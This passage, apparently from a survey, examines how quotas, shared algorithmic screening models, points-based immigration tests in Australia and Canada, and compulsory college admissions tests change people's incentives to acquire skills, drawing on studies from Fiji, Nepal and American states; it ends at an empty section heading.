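Laboratory tests give more support to the prediction that a quota can end a stereotype than to the prediction that the stereotype can persist under one. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the first outcome but could not reproduce the second, because participants invested more than the theory predicts. In Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, subsidies to firms for hiring from the disadvantaged group nearly eliminated discrimination while firms were receiving them, but the theory also predicts that a large enough intervention has effects that last after it ends. Participants in a laboratory also don't spend years acquiring a skill, so the field evidence from school admissions is a more realistic test of how quotas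 affect effort.

### When a model reads one group better

Coate and Loury assume that equally qualified people produce the same signals whatever their group. This is often false, for example when letters of recommendation describe equally competent men and women in different terms. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends their model to such cases and to assessments that use many features.

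Suppose two groups are the same size and passing is worth 0.8. A rule fitted to either group sorts its members perfectly but misjudges 20% of the other group. If the gatekeeper fits its rule to group A, 80% of A and 48% of B will qualify. A compromise rule would misjudge 10% of each group, and 64% of each would qualify. Liu and colleagues show that this balance is unstable if the gatekeeper gains more from a qualified hire than it loses from an unqualified one. As soon as one group has slightly more qualified members, the gatekeeper does best to fit the rule to that group, which widens the gap. If the gatekeeper loses more from an unqualified hire than it gains from a qualified one, it fits the rule to the group with fewer qualified members. That group then overtakes the other, and the rule switches back and forth indefinitely.

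Separate rules for each group would solve the problem here, since 80% of each group would qualify. But they can do harm when no rule sorts even one group perfectly, which is usually the case. In the two-standard example, one group stays at 25% because the groups can be treated separately. Liu and colleagues simulated their model with the same American credit scores as Milli and colleagues. With costs spread evenly, separate rules raised the share of white and Asian people who qualified and lowered the share of Black and Hispanic people who did. These changes were under three percentage points, but much larger under other assumptions about costs.

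Subsidising the cost of qualifying creates a better equilibrium in this model, but the group may not reach it. In one simulation, a large subsidy to the Black group lowered its average qualification rate because the gatekeeper's rule and the group's response began to cycle. Liu and colleagues assume that the gatekeeper learns whether everyone is qualified, including people it rejects. They also assume that qualifying is within a person's control, but warn that a good business operator can still default on a loan because of an economic shock.

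A group can also be at a disadvantage because it is small. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, simulated a population in which 20% of people belonged to a minority whose qualified members looked different from the majority's. Repeated retraining converged on a model that was about 89% accurate for the majority and 54% for the minority. A method that gives more weight to the cases with the largest errors changed these accuracies to roughly 70% and 66%, but lowered overall accuracy from about 84% to about 70%. The simulated people could change their features but not their qualifications. If they could also have chosen whether to qualify, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, a screener little better than chance for the minority would have given its members hardly any reason to do so.

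### Effects that come after the decision

In these models people respond to the standard before anyone assesses them, but a decision can also change them afterwards. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a bank whose borrowers gain 75 points on their credit score if they repay and lose 150 if they default. A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default loses the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank lends only to people whose chance of repayment is above 80%.

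People with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying would benefit from loans that the bank refuses. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend somewhat more to a disadvantaged group therefore helps that group, but a rule that makes it lend to people whose chance is far below 67% lowers the group's average score. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying loses 15 points on average. Liu and colleagues tested two rules on American credit data. Requiring equal lending rates for Black and white applicants lowered the average score of the Black group. Requiring equal lending rates among people who would repay had about the same effect on that group as letting the bank maximise profit.

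Neither rule is better in general. The second can lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank was so cautious that neither rule did any harm. Both rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates how reliably the group repays, which is often the reason for wanting such a rule.

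*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, treats this delayed impact as a case of performative prediction. The same logic may hold in hiring, where someone who is hired and loses the job within months could end up worse off than if they had never been hired. But the lending model assumes that rejection has no effect on people. A year of rejections can erode a job seeker's skills and confidence, so the model probably understates the benefit of a more generous hiring standard. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes training a model under limits on delayed effects, which requires measuring how each decision later affected the person.

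### A field test at the checkout

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) looked for self-fulfilling expectations in 34 French supermarkets by following 204 new cashiers, 28% of whom had North African or sub-Saharan African names. A computer assigned their shifts, so they worked with different managers on different days without choosing them. The researchers measured each manager's bias with an implicit association test, which compares how quickly people pair North African and French names with words for good and bad workers.

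Minority cashiers did worse on days with more biased managers. For each standard deviation increase in manager bias, their absence rate rose by about one percentage point (the average for all cashiers was 1.6%), they scanned about 1.5% fewer items a minute, and they took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. Majority cashiers did not do worse under biased managers. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them, and the evidence better fits the explanation that biased managers interacted with them less.

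On average, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, but with unbiased managers the minority cashiers served 9% more customers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm held minority applicants to a higher hiring standard because biased managers lowered their performance. An auditor who compared only the two groups' average performance would have found no difference and missed both the bias and the higher standard. A hiring model trained on the same records would underestimate how well minority applicants could perform under unbiased managers.

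The researchers did not observe the hiring standard directly. They studied daily effort, not the decision to acquire a skill, and they note that their method can't detect skills that cashiers failed to learn under biased managers. That decision is central to Coate and Loury's model, and the best evidence that selection rules influence it comes from migration, among Indo-Fijians and Gurkha recruits. The managers also took the bias test an average of 17 months after the period studied, and scores on such tests vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. Such noise would usually make the measured effects too small. Cashiers also know which manager is on duty, while most applicants know little about the model that screens them.

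### When the number of places is fixed

In the examples so far, the gatekeeper could pass everyone who met its standard. Universities and visa schemes often have a fixed number of places, in which case extra effort may not change who gets them. Suppose there are only 400 places in the earlier cutoff example, where each added point takes 0.1 units of effort. The cutoff then rises to 70, because at any lower cutoff more than 400 people would pass. The 400 people with the highest true scores win, as they would have if nobody had added any points, but they spend 55 units of effort in total. If a new tool halves the effort needed for each point, the cutoff rises to 80. The same 400 people win, but they now spend 105 units.

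If the added points reflect real learning, the effort isn't wasted, because 200 of the winners now know more. But people with true scores below 60 give up, as they did under the fixed cutoff of 70.

Groups also become rivals when the number of places is fixed. In the two-standard example, raising the qualified share of one group to 60% takes nothing from the other. Now suppose that two groups of 1,000, one 25% qualified and the other 60%, compete for 772 places, the number who pass today. If the gatekeeper held both groups to one standard that filled the same places, about 44% of each group would become qualified. The number of qualified people would rise from 850 to about 890, but the gatekeeper would hire about 560 of them instead of 615.

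The balance would also be fragile. Once either group had slightly more qualified members, a gatekeeper free to treat the groups separately would fill its last places from that group. This would strengthen that group's incentive to qualify and weaken the other's, until the shares of qualified members returned to about 60% in one group and 25% in the other. A temporary quota may therefore fail when the number of places is fixed, even if it works when places are unlimited.

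### When many employers use one model

Coate and Loury describe employers who all hold the same belief about a group but judge applicants separately, so an applicant misjudged by one employer may do better with the next. A shared AI model removes that second chance. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers and has a 30% chance of passing at each. If the employers' errors are independent, the person has an 83% chance of passing at least once. If all five use the same model and it always gives that person the same verdict, the chance is 30%.

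Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can hurt employers as well. In their model, firms that all adopt the same algorithm can end up with worse hires on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. When firms hire in turn from one ranking, later firms get no independent opinion of the people who are left. Bommasani and colleagues tested a related worry in 2022 and found that models trained on the same data tend to fail the same people. Their results for systems built on the same underlying AI model were mixed.

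Employers that use the same vendor don't necessarily use the same model. In the pymetrics study, no sampled applicant would have failed everywhere. Employers that give the same language model the same instructions would probably get matching results more often than the pymetrics models did, and they might all favour the same style of writing.

A shared model also gives applicants more reason to adapt to it. Suppose a change to an application raises the chance of passing a screen that rewards it from 30% to 60%. If five employers screen independently and only one rewards the change, the chance of passing at least one screen rises from 83% to 90%. If all five share a model that rewards it, that chance rises from 30% to 60%. An applicant who wouldn't work for a month to gain 7 percentage points might well do so to gain 30. More people will therefore adopt whatever the model rewards, whether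 that is a real skill they have to learn or a phrase they can copy.

A vendor can be large enough to change a group's incentives when a single employer can't. In the two-standard example, a vendor whose model screened for more than about 13% of jobs could start the move to the higher base rate by adopting the lenient standard, though it would assess the first cohort less accurately. A vendor that trained its model on past applicants and tuned it for accuracy would choose the strict standard instead, and every employer using the model would help keep the group's base rate at 25%.

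## Points-based immigration

Some governments select skilled migrants with a points test, which gives each applicant a set number of points for characteristics such as age, education, language skills and work experience, and adds them up. Canada began using one in 1967, Australia in 1987 and New Zealand in 1988. These governments mostly try to predict how much a migrant will earn. They publish their rules, and a visa can be valuable enough for people to spend years preparing for one.

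### How a points test works

*Human Capital Investment under Exit Options* (Chand and Clemens, 2019) lists the points that counted towards Australia's independent skilled visa over two decades. In 1995 the pass mark was 110. Applicants aged 25 to 29 with the best English result got 30 points for age and 20 for English, so they needed another 60 for qualifications and experience. The table shows the totals for these applicants if they had trained for one of Australia's priority occupations.

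| Qualification and experience | Total in 1995 (pass mark 110) | Total in 2002 (pass mark 115) |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, more than three years' experience | 130, passes | 120, passes |
| Degree, less than three years' experience | 110, passes | 110, fails |
| Diploma, more than three years' experience | 105, fails | 100, fails |

In 1995 a new graduate passed, while an experienced worker with a diploma fell five points short. By 2002 the new graduate also fell five points short, but could make up the difference by being fluent in a "community language", such as Hindi or Fijian. Some students who chose a degree with the 1995 rules in mind may have been assessed under the 2002 ones.

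Canada ranks applicants instead of setting a pass mark. Its immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), does this through an online system called Express Entry. *Consultations on Reforms to Express Entry’s Federal High Skilled Programs* explains that people who meet the minimum requirements enter a pool, where the Comprehensive Ranking System scores each of them out of 1,200 points. In regular draws, IRCC invites the people with the highest scores to apply for permanent residence. The cutoff is the score of the last person invited.

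According to IRCC's *Express Entry Year-End Report 2024*, people created 468,073 profiles that year, 73% of them eligible, and IRCC issued 98,903 invitations, or about 29 for every 100 eligible profiles. Because places are limited, a point that everyone gains only raises the cutoff, as in the earlier example with 400 places.

### Fiji after the 1987 coups

Some of the best evidence that people study in order to migrate comes from Fiji. In 1987 it had 722,000 inhabitants, about half of them indigenous Fijians and half Indo-Fijians, most of them descendants of Indian indentured labourers. That year army officers staged two coups that few people had expected. The new government reserved at least half of public service jobs for indigenous Fijians and favoured them for university scholarships, and many Indo-Fijians decided to leave. Over the next 20 years, emigration left the Indo-Fijian population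 about a third smaller than it would have been if it had grown as fast as the indigenous one. Most emigrants went to Australia, New Zealand or Canada, and most of those who could get visas were skilled workers and their families.

Chand and Clemens compared the two groups using complete census records. Among people who came of age before the coups, the share with tertiary education was about 3 percentage points higher for Indo-Fijians. Among those turning 18 in 1996, the gap was over 11 points. The researchers count Form 7, which pupils usually enter at 18, as the first year of tertiary education, so the gap for the youngest people reflects who had stayed in education, not who had finished a degree.

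This extra study has to be weighed against the emigration of educated people. The table shows both as shares of each group's workforce in Fiji.

| | Indo-Fijians, 1986 | Indo-Fijians, 1996 | Indigenous Fijians, 1986 | Indigenous Fijians, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated emigrants living abroad | 1.1% | 4.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Workers in Fiji with tertiary education | 5.3% | 12.6% | 3.3% | 10.3% |

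The first row rose by 3.08 points more for Indo-Fijians than for indigenous Fijians. Chand and Clemens estimate that emigration alone would have lowered the skilled share of Indo-Fijian workers by that much relative to indigenous workers. Instead, the skilled share rose by 0.34 points more for Indo-Fijians, so they conclude that newly acquired education more than made up for the people who left. Both groups became much better educated over the decade, and these figures measure only the difference between them.

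The figure of 3.08 probably overstates the loss, because less educated people left too. If the Indo-Fijian workforce had grown as fast as the indigenous one, it would have had about 215,000 people in 1996 instead of 181,000. If those 34,000 had stayed, including the roughly 5,900 educated people who had joined those abroad since 1986, the skilled share would have been about 13.4% instead of 12.6%. On this rough count, emigration lowered the share by less than one point, so it took less new study to make up the loss. The 11-point gap among young people doesn't depend on this calculation.

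### What Indo-Fijians chose to study

The shock in Fiji was the coups, not a change in a points test. Australia and New Zealand introduced their points tests at about the same time, but the tests applied to both Indo-Fijians and indigenous Fijians, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the tests' effect. The evidence that the points mattered comes from what Indo-Fijians studied.

The Australian test gave points for tertiary education but none for secondary school. Before the coups, Indo-Fijians and indigenous Fijians enrolled in Form 7 at about the same rate. In 1991, when the education ministry resumed publishing figures, the Indo-Fijian rate was nine percentage points higher. There was no comparable jump in the two secondary school years that Chand and Clemens examined, although there was plenty of room for one, since only about 15% of 17-year-olds had reached Form 6 before the coups.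 Secondary enrolment among Indo-Fijians began to pull ahead about seven years later, perhaps because families of younger children had realised that they would need secondary school to get a degree.

Chand and Clemens also counted graduates of the University of the South Pacific from its printed graduation programmes, identifying their ethnicity from their names. Three of its four faculties taught subjects that earned points in Australia, such as computing, accounting and teaching. The fourth taught subjects that did not, such as tourism, agriculture and environmental science. After the coups, Indo-Fijian graduates came to far outnumber indigenous graduates, mainly in the three faculties whose subjects earned points. This pattern fits students responding to the points, but accounting and computing also lead to good private-sector jobs in Fiji, so some students might have chosen them anyway.

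### Why the chance to leave mattered

Discrimination usually makes education less attractive, because it lowers what a qualified person can earn. Suppose a year of study would add 150 to a person's earnings in Australia and used to add 100 in Fiji, but discrimination has cut the Fijian figure to 80. For people who can't leave, the year is now worth only 80, so fewer of them will study. For people who plan to apply for a visa and have an even chance of getting it, the year is worth 115 on average. The coups can therefore increase the amount of study, even though they lower its value in Fiji, if they lead many people to plan on leaving. Those who don't get a visa use their education in Fiji.

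Chand and Clemens argue by elimination. In their model, if nobody can leave, discrimination reduces education because education pays less. If people can leave but the prospect of leaving doesn't affect how much they study, discrimination still reduces education at home by driving educated people abroad. Education at home can hold steady or rise only if the prospect of leaving makes people study more. Emigration rose and education at home did not fall, so Chand and Clemens conclude that the prospect of leaving was necessary for the extra study.

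The proof depends on discrimination lowering the value of education at home. Indo-Fijians who could no longer count on a public job might have needed a degree to compete for private ones, and would then have studied more even if they could not emigrate. Chand and Clemens argue that this explanation would require many young people to have misjudged their future, since about a quarter of their age group emigrated within a decade. They also cite Helen Tavola, who studied Fiji's secondary schools at the time and reported that Indian students wanted qualifications "with a long-term view to emigrating".

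Money sent home by emigrants could have paid for Indo-Fijians' extra study, but adjusting for income and cash gifts didn't shrink the gap in education spending. In a 2002–03 household survey, Indo-Fijian families spent 124 Fijian dollars more on tertiary education than indigenous families did before the adjustment, and 129 dollars more after it. Graduates might also have kept studying because they couldn't find work, but unemployment rose only from 2.6% to 3.0% among educated Indo-Fijians, compared with a rise from 1.4% to 3.4% among educated indigenous Fijians. Scholarships can't explain the difference either, because the government directed them mainly to indigenous students.

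These checks make the rival explanations less likely but do not rule them out, and Chand and Clemens describe the checks as non-experimental. They also warn that their findings may not apply to other countries. Few gatekeepers will face a group whose prospects at home worsen so suddenly.

### Schooling requirements in Nepal

The British Army has long recruited Nepali soldiers, mostly from the Gurkha ethnic groups. It began requiring at least eight years of schooling in 1993 and raised this to ten in 1998. Devpolicy's *Thinking about brain drain* (2019) summarises a study by the economist Slesh Shrestha, who compared Gurkha men young enough to respond to the new rules with those who had already left school. To allow for general improvements in schooling, Shrestha made the same comparison among men from other ethnic groups. The requirements raised Gurkha men's schooling by about 1.2 years on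 average.

The army takes only a few hundred Nepalis a year, so almost none of the men who stayed at school longer became British soldiers. Those who remained in Nepal also found better work than similar men from other groups, which suggests they had learned something useful and not just met a formal requirement. These men kept the benefit of their extra schooling after the army rejected them, but the army's records of its recruits wouldn't show it.

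A study of Cape Verde, an island country off West Africa, also found that when a person's chance of migrating later rose by ten percentage points, their chance of completing intermediate school rose by four.

Migration can also reduce schooling if the jobs abroad don't require it. Chand and Clemens cite studies finding that migration lowered investment in schooling in Mexico and rural China, where many people move to jobs that pay well by local standards but need little education. One of the studies, by Yao Pan, examined what happened when China removed selective restrictions on migration. A gatekeeper that opens a route without an education requirement can therefore also change what people study.

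Schooling can also rise for reasons unrelated to selection rules. In the Philippines, the economist Caroline Theoharides found that secondary enrolment rose when more people left to work abroad, mainly because their earnings raised incomes at home. A rise in schooling after a visa route opens is therefore weak evidence of a response to its rules. Random allocation would show whether the rules caused the rise, but visa lotteries are rare. Devpolicy reports that most other methods misjudged the effects of migration by 20% to 83% when compared with one such lottery, for Tongans moving to New Zealand. The Fiji and Nepal studies had no lottery, but their comparisons of groups and age cohorts are more careful than a simple before-and-after count.

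### Cooks and hairdressers in Australia

In Fiji and Nepal, people worked for qualifications that were hard to get and useful elsewhere. In Australia in the mid-2000s, however, a short vocational course in cooking or hairdressing could lead to permanent residence. From 2001 the government had let overseas students apply for a skilled visa straight after finishing a course in the country. By then, cooks and hairdressers were also on its list of occupations in demand, which earned extra points.

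International enrolments in Australian vocational courses rose from roughly 65,000 in 2005 to about 230,000 in 2009. In 2010 the government replaced its list of occupations favoured for migration with a shorter one that left out cooks and hairdressers, and by 2012 enrolments had fallen to roughly 150,000. These totals cover all vocational subjects, not just cookery and hairdressing. A rising Australian dollar, a series of widely publicised attacks on Indian students in 2009, and stricter checks on student visa applications also deterred students. The timing suggests that many students had enrolled to qualify for a skilled migration visa, but the totals can't show how many.

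Enrolment figures also don't measure whether the students meant to work as cooks, but tax records offer some evidence. Varela and Breunig, economists at the Australian National University, found in *Designing points-tested visas for Australia using Mincer regression models* (2026) that migrants who nominate a low-paid occupation are much less likely to work in it afterwards than those who nominate a well-paid one. They therefore advise against using points-tested visas to fill shortages in low-paid jobs. Some of these migrants may have named an occupation only to get the visa, while others may have arrived intending to cook and found something better. In both cases the government gets fewer cooks than its list was meant to attract.

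Canada's points for studying in the country show a similar pattern. A candidate gets 15 points for a Canadian qualification that takes one or two years and 30 for one that takes at least three. IRCC reports that 76% of the candidates who received these points from 2023 to 2025 had the shorter kind, from a college. Immigrants with one or two years of Canadian college earn slightly less than otherwise similar immigrants who never studied in Canada, while those with a Canadian bachelor's degree or higher earn slightly more. The points therefore went mostly to people with a type of qualification that isn't associated with higher pay, though the figures don't show that the points led anyone to enrol, and students may have chosen college for other reasons.

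### Which points predict earnings

Varela and Breunig propose setting the points for each characteristic by its link to earnings. They use a standard Mincer regression, which estimates how pay varies with education, experience and other characteristics. If it predicts that a migrant with a doctorate will earn 33% more than one with the minimum qualification, the doctorate gets 33 points. They estimate the model from tax and visa records of people who came to Australia on points-tested visas, then give extra weight to youth because younger migrants will pay tax for longer.

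Four parts of the current Australian test did not predict earnings: points for knowing a community language, studying in a regional area, having specialist qualifications, and completing a Professional Year, a job-readiness course for recent graduates in fields such as accounting and computing. Varela and Breunig recommend removing all four. The table compares their results with IRCC's account of its own ranking system.

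| What earns or could earn points | Link to earnings in Australia | Link to earnings in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Strong | Not stated separately |
| Earnings in the country on a temporary visa | Would add most to the test | Among the strongest |
| Job offer | Not tested | Strong |
| Studying in the country | No gain | Slightly negative for short college courses, slightly positive for degrees |
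| Partner's characteristics | Add little | Weak |
| Sibling in the country | Not tested | Weak |

The Australian tax records aren't linked to the points that people claimed, so Varela and Breunig had to infer the points from sources such as the census. They don't expect this to change their findings much, but it makes the estimates less reliable for factors such as a Professional Year than for age or education.

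Their finding also doesn't show whether a component never predicted earnings or stopped predicting them once applicants got points for it. Suppose the keenest graduates used to take a job-readiness course and went on to earn 10% more. If the course is then worth five points, graduates who are five points short will take it too, and the 10% difference may shrink or disappear. Comparing earnings before and after the points were introduced could distinguish the two explanations. In either case, applicants spend time and money on something that doesn't improve the selection, and the government could stop that by dropping the points.

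A weak component of a points test can decide who passes. The new graduate of 2002 in the first table passed only with the five points for a community language, in this case Hindi. If Hindi doesn't predict earnings, the test accepted one applicant and rejected another with the same expected earnings.

In Canada, candidates have to say whether their partner will come with them, and a partner with little education or weak language skills could lower the candidate's score. IRCC acknowledges that this may have influenced whether people chose to immigrate as a family, though it gives no count of such cases. Partner points were also of little use for prediction. Varela and Breunig found that the main applicant's characteristics alone predict a couple's earnings almost as well as both partners' do, because people with high earnings tend to have partners with high earnings.

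Earnings on a temporary visa are the most promising addition to the points test, but also the most likely to change once they count. Their strong link to later earnings was observed when migrants got no points for them. Varela and Breunig point out that temporary migrants would adapt to such a rule, with good and bad effects that are hard to predict. Some would look for better jobs, which is what the government wants. Others might work very long hours for a year or two, or arrange with an employer to report a higher salary than they receive. Varela and Breunig still prefer a test that counts these earnings, because they expect it to select the migrants with the best economic outcomes.

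### Job offers in Canada

Canada has already stopped awarding points for job offers, a strong predictor, because people were buying them. Until 25 March 2025, a valid offer was worth 50 or 200 points (Business Today, 2025). The larger award was worth more than a doctorate, since a candidate could get at most 150 points for education. Offers often had to come with a labour market impact assessment, a government document confirming that hiring a foreign worker would not harm Canadian workers. Some employers and agents sold these assessments illegally.

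In December 2024, Marc Miller, then the immigration minister, said that ending the points for job offers would remove the incentive to "purchase an LMIA" (labour market impact assessment), according to CIC News (2025). IRCC's *Canada takes action to reduce fraud in Express Entry system* (2024) called the change temporary and did not estimate how many candidates had bought an LMIA. IRCC later listed job offers among the strong predictors that its ranking system lacked. Removing the points fits Frankel and Kartik's advice to give less weight to data that people can game, although IRCC cut the weight to zero rather than only lowering it.

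Points for job offers returned in a different form on 3 November 2026. Under IRCC's *2026 Changes to points for Canadian work experience and job offers* (2026), an offer counts only if it is in a high-wage occupation, meaning one whose median wage in Canada is at least 1.3 times the national median. The candidate's own salary doesn't matter. IRCC's earlier proposal gave bricklayers and financial analysts as examples of occupations just above this threshold, and doctors as an example of one paying at least twice the national median.

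Candidates can get points for either a job offer or their Canadian work experience, whichever is worth more. For people without an accompanying partner, the most a job offer can add depends on their experience.

| Canadian work experience | Points for experience | Points with a job offer worth 100 | Gain from the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Longest that counts, not in a high-wage occupation | 80 | 100 | 20 |
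| Longest that counts, with full high-wage points | 150 | 150 | 0 |

A job offer is therefore worth most to people who have never worked in Canada. Someone already established in a well-paid occupation there has no reason to buy one for the points.

Awarding points for an occupation's median wage makes some kinds of gaming much harder, because no single applicant can change that median. In its proposal, IRCC mentioned people working excessive hours in low-wage jobs to show a high income, a tactic that now earns no points. IRCC also argued that high-wage jobs often need specialised skills, which makes it easier to check whether a candidate is qualified. IRCC's *Canada refocusing Express Entry on top talent that drives economic growth* (2026) ended the requirement for a labour market impact assessment, so nobody needs to buy one to get these points.

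But people can still buy the job offer itself. An employer who used to sell assessments could sell offers instead, and the assessment no longer provides a separate check. IRCC says it will continue to confirm that offers are genuine, and *New Express Entry Job Offers Must Pass 9 IRCC Checks* (Singh, 2026) lists nine requirements an offer must meet. How well the new rule works depends on those checks.

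An employer and a candidate could also misstate the occupation. Points depend on the occupation rather than the actual pay, so unless a check catches it, a candidate gets the same points for an engineer's job that pays well below the usual salary, or for an office assistant's job described as a manager's. A rule based on actual pay would catch the first case more easily. Varela and Breunig describe two such rules. The United Kingdom requires migrants to earn the going rate for their occupation, and New Zealand lets temporary migrants qualify for permanent residence through either their income or their qualifications. Canada's rule ignores actual pay, which makes the points harder to inflate. It also gives no points to an outstanding chef who earns twice the national median if the median chef earns too little for the occupation to count.

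The rule may also influence which jobs people train for. More candidates might train as electricians, which IRCC gives as an example of a high-wage occupation. That would be an improvement if they then worked as electricians, but the Australian evidence on nominated occupations is a reason to check whether they do.

It's too early to see any of these responses. IRCC announced the details on 16 October, 18 days before they took effect, and then recalculated the scores of everyone already in the pool. IRCC's *Changes to Express Entry for high-wage occupations* (2026) advised people to update their profiles, and most had time to do that but not to change careers. The first draws under the new rule will therefore mostly show how it ranks people who prepared for the old one. The rule's effect on who trains for which job could take years to appear.

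### French speakers and lower cutoffs

Canada also runs separate draws for candidates who speak French, to support French-speaking communities outside Quebec. It introduced these draws in 2023 and had invited over 61,700 people through them by October 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Francophone Immigration*. Moving2Canada (2026), a site for prospective migrants, counts 48,000 such invitations in 2025 alone. Higher earnings are not the main aim of these draws, and IRCC classes the extra points for French among its weaker predictors of earnings.

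Canada's Express Entry draws for French speakers have much lower cutoffs than its other draws. *The Express Entry pool is running lower on French speakers* (Moosapeta, 2026) lists five French draws between February and April 2026 with cutoffs from 393 to 419. Two April draws for people with Canadian work experience had cutoffs of 515 and 514. A candidate with 420 points would have missed both but, with good enough French, would have been invited in any of the five French draws. IRCC's ranking system gives at most 50 extra points for French, so qualifying for the French draws can be worth about twice as much as those points.

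That is a strong incentive to learn French, and also a strong incentive for people who already speak it to apply. The available data fit the second response better. France Éducation international, a French public body, runs the TCF, one of the two main French tests that Canada accepts. Its *Cameroun* (2026) reports a very strong rise in candidates for the Canadian version of the test in Cameroon, where French is an official language. People there registered for the TCF 36,895 times in 2025, counting every version. Most Cameroonians who take the test probably didn't learn French because of the draws.

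The evidence from inside Canada is less clear. France Éducation international's *Canada* (2026) lists very strong growth in the Canadian version of the test among its highlights, while the highlights in its *Canada* (2025) did not mention such growth. Registrations in Canada reached 67,413 in 2025, but this figure again covers every version, including the one for Quebec, and some people probably took a test more than once. The Paris chamber of commerce runs the other test, the TEF. Le français des affaires' *Les chiffres clés 2025* (2026) records 130,500 candidates worldwide for the TEF and the chamber's professional French diplomas in 2025, and 47% of the TEF candidates took the Canadian version. The busiest countries were Canada, France, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Haiti, all of which have French as an official language.

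None of these figures separates adults who learned French for the visa from people who grew up speaking it. Moving2Canada reports that about 78% of the French-speaking candidates invited in 2025 were outside Canada. That is consistent with French speakers abroad hearing about the draws and applying, but the 78% would also include an engineer in India who had spent two years learning French.

IRCC's data on the pool don't show whether the number of French-speaking candidates was rising. In 2024, about 31,000 eligible profiles, or 9%, qualified for the French category, but the report covers only that year. A profile expires after a year, so at most 31,000 people could have carried over into 2025, and at least 17,000 of the 48,000 invitations that year must have gone to newer candidates. That minimum is well below the 31,000 who entered in 2024, so it doesn't show that more French speakers were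 arriving than before.

Cutoffs can't show whether people are responding to the draws, because each draw also removes people from the pool. Suppose 10,000 French speakers have scores spread evenly from 380 to 480. A draw of 4,000 invites everyone above 440. If nobody new enters, the next draw of 4,000 invites everyone above 400, so the cutoff falls by 40 points although no one has changed anything. If 4,000 new people with the same spread of scores enter between the draws, the second cutoff is about 423, which is still lower than the first even though the draws may have attracted thousands of people.

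Something like this seems to have happened in April 2026. Two draws of 4,000 people, two weeks apart, had cutoffs of 419 and 400. Moosapeta concludes that IRCC was using up its pool of French-speaking candidates, but notes that the flow of new ones was unknown. The cutoff went up again in May (CIC News, *French-speaking Express Entry candidates receive invitations at higher CRS cut-off*, 2026). A draw of 5,000 people on 27 October had a cutoff of 407 (table in CIC News, 2026).

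That October draw was larger than the one on 29 April but had a higher cutoff, so more French speakers with scores above 400 were in the pool than in April. New candidates had therefore replaced those IRCC invited, or candidates already in the pool had raised their scores. Some may have passed a French test for the first time and others may have gained a year of work experience, but the cutoff alone isn't enough to tell which.

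## Admissions tests

Universities mostly want to know how well applicants will do in their courses, and many American colleges have used a standardised test to help predict this. The two main tests are the SAT, scored out of 1,600, and the ACT, scored out of 36. Students usually take one of them in their last two years of high school, and colleges consider the score alongside school grades. States, courts and universities have changed admissions rules many times, rarely all at once, so researchers can compare students who faced different rules.

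### Able students who stayed away

Before 2001, students in Colorado and Illinois chose whether to take the ACT, and most of those who took it were considering a selective college. That year both states began giving it to all eleventh graders in public high schools. *Learning from the Test* (Goodman, 2013) compared the two states with their neighbours, where the test stayed voluntary, before and after the change.

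| | Colorado | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh graders who took the test only because they had to | 45% | 39% |
| Change in the average score | about −1.5 points | about −1.5 points |
| Growth in the number scoring 18 to 20 | 60% | 55% |
| Growth in the number scoring above 23 | 40% | 25% |

The average fell because the newcomers scored lower than the volunteers. But between 40% and 45% of the newcomers scored high enough for a college with competitive admissions, the least demanding of which usually look for a score of about 18. A college that looked only at the average would have thought its potential applicants were getting weaker, even though the number it might want to admit was rising.

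Goodman asks why these students hadn't taken the test voluntarily. In the paper's model, a student should take it if the chance of getting into a selective college, multiplied by the extra value they place on attending one rather than an unselective college, exceeds the cost of taking the test. The fee was about $50. If a student values the time and trouble at another $100 and the selective college at an extra $10,000, any chance of admission above 1.5% is enough. Students who went on to score well had far better odds than that, so either they didn't want to attend a selective college or they thought they had almost no chance of getting in.

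Many of these students did want to attend a selective college, as their later choices show. Enrolment at selective colleges rose by 10% to 20% relative to other states, depending on how Goodman defines "selective", and about a fifth of the newly discovered high scorers enrolled at one. Total college enrolment didn't change. In the published version (2016), Goodman explains that students moved to selective colleges from colleges without competitive admissions. Goodman concludes that many able students greatly underestimate their chances of admission. The application rule in the model of Horowitz and colleagues assumes that people know how a gatekeeper treats their group, but a large share of these students apparently didn't.

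A compulsory test informs students, but it also makes testing easier. The state arranges it, often pays for it, and holds it in school, so nobody has to register or travel. Some students may have had a fair idea of their chances but never got round to signing up. For a college, the result is the same as when students misjudge their chances. Telling students their odds would help only those who misjudge them, while a free test during the school day would help both groups.

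*ACT for All* (Hyman, 2017) found that when testing was voluntary, for every ten poor students who took the ACT or SAT and scored as ready for college, another five would have done so but took neither test. Hyman also estimated how Michigan's compulsory ACT affected college enrolment, according to the Fordham Institute's *How mandatory college entrance exams affect matriculation*. He matched similar high schools that did and did not already have a test centre in the building, and compared how their college enrolment changed. The mandate should have raised test-taking slightly more in schools without a centre.

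The study found small increases in enrolment at four-year colleges. The true effect was probably larger, because schools with a test centre also had to test everyone, and the comparison leaves out any gains at those schools. Chalkbeat's *When states pay for the SAT or ACT, more poor students go to college* reports that a similar study of Maine's compulsory SAT found increases of 2 to 3 percentage points. Per dollar, Michigan's policy raised enrolment more than tuition aid did. Hyman still calls the policy "far from a cure-all", and students who learn that they could get in still have to apply, pay and move.

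### What preparation adds to a score

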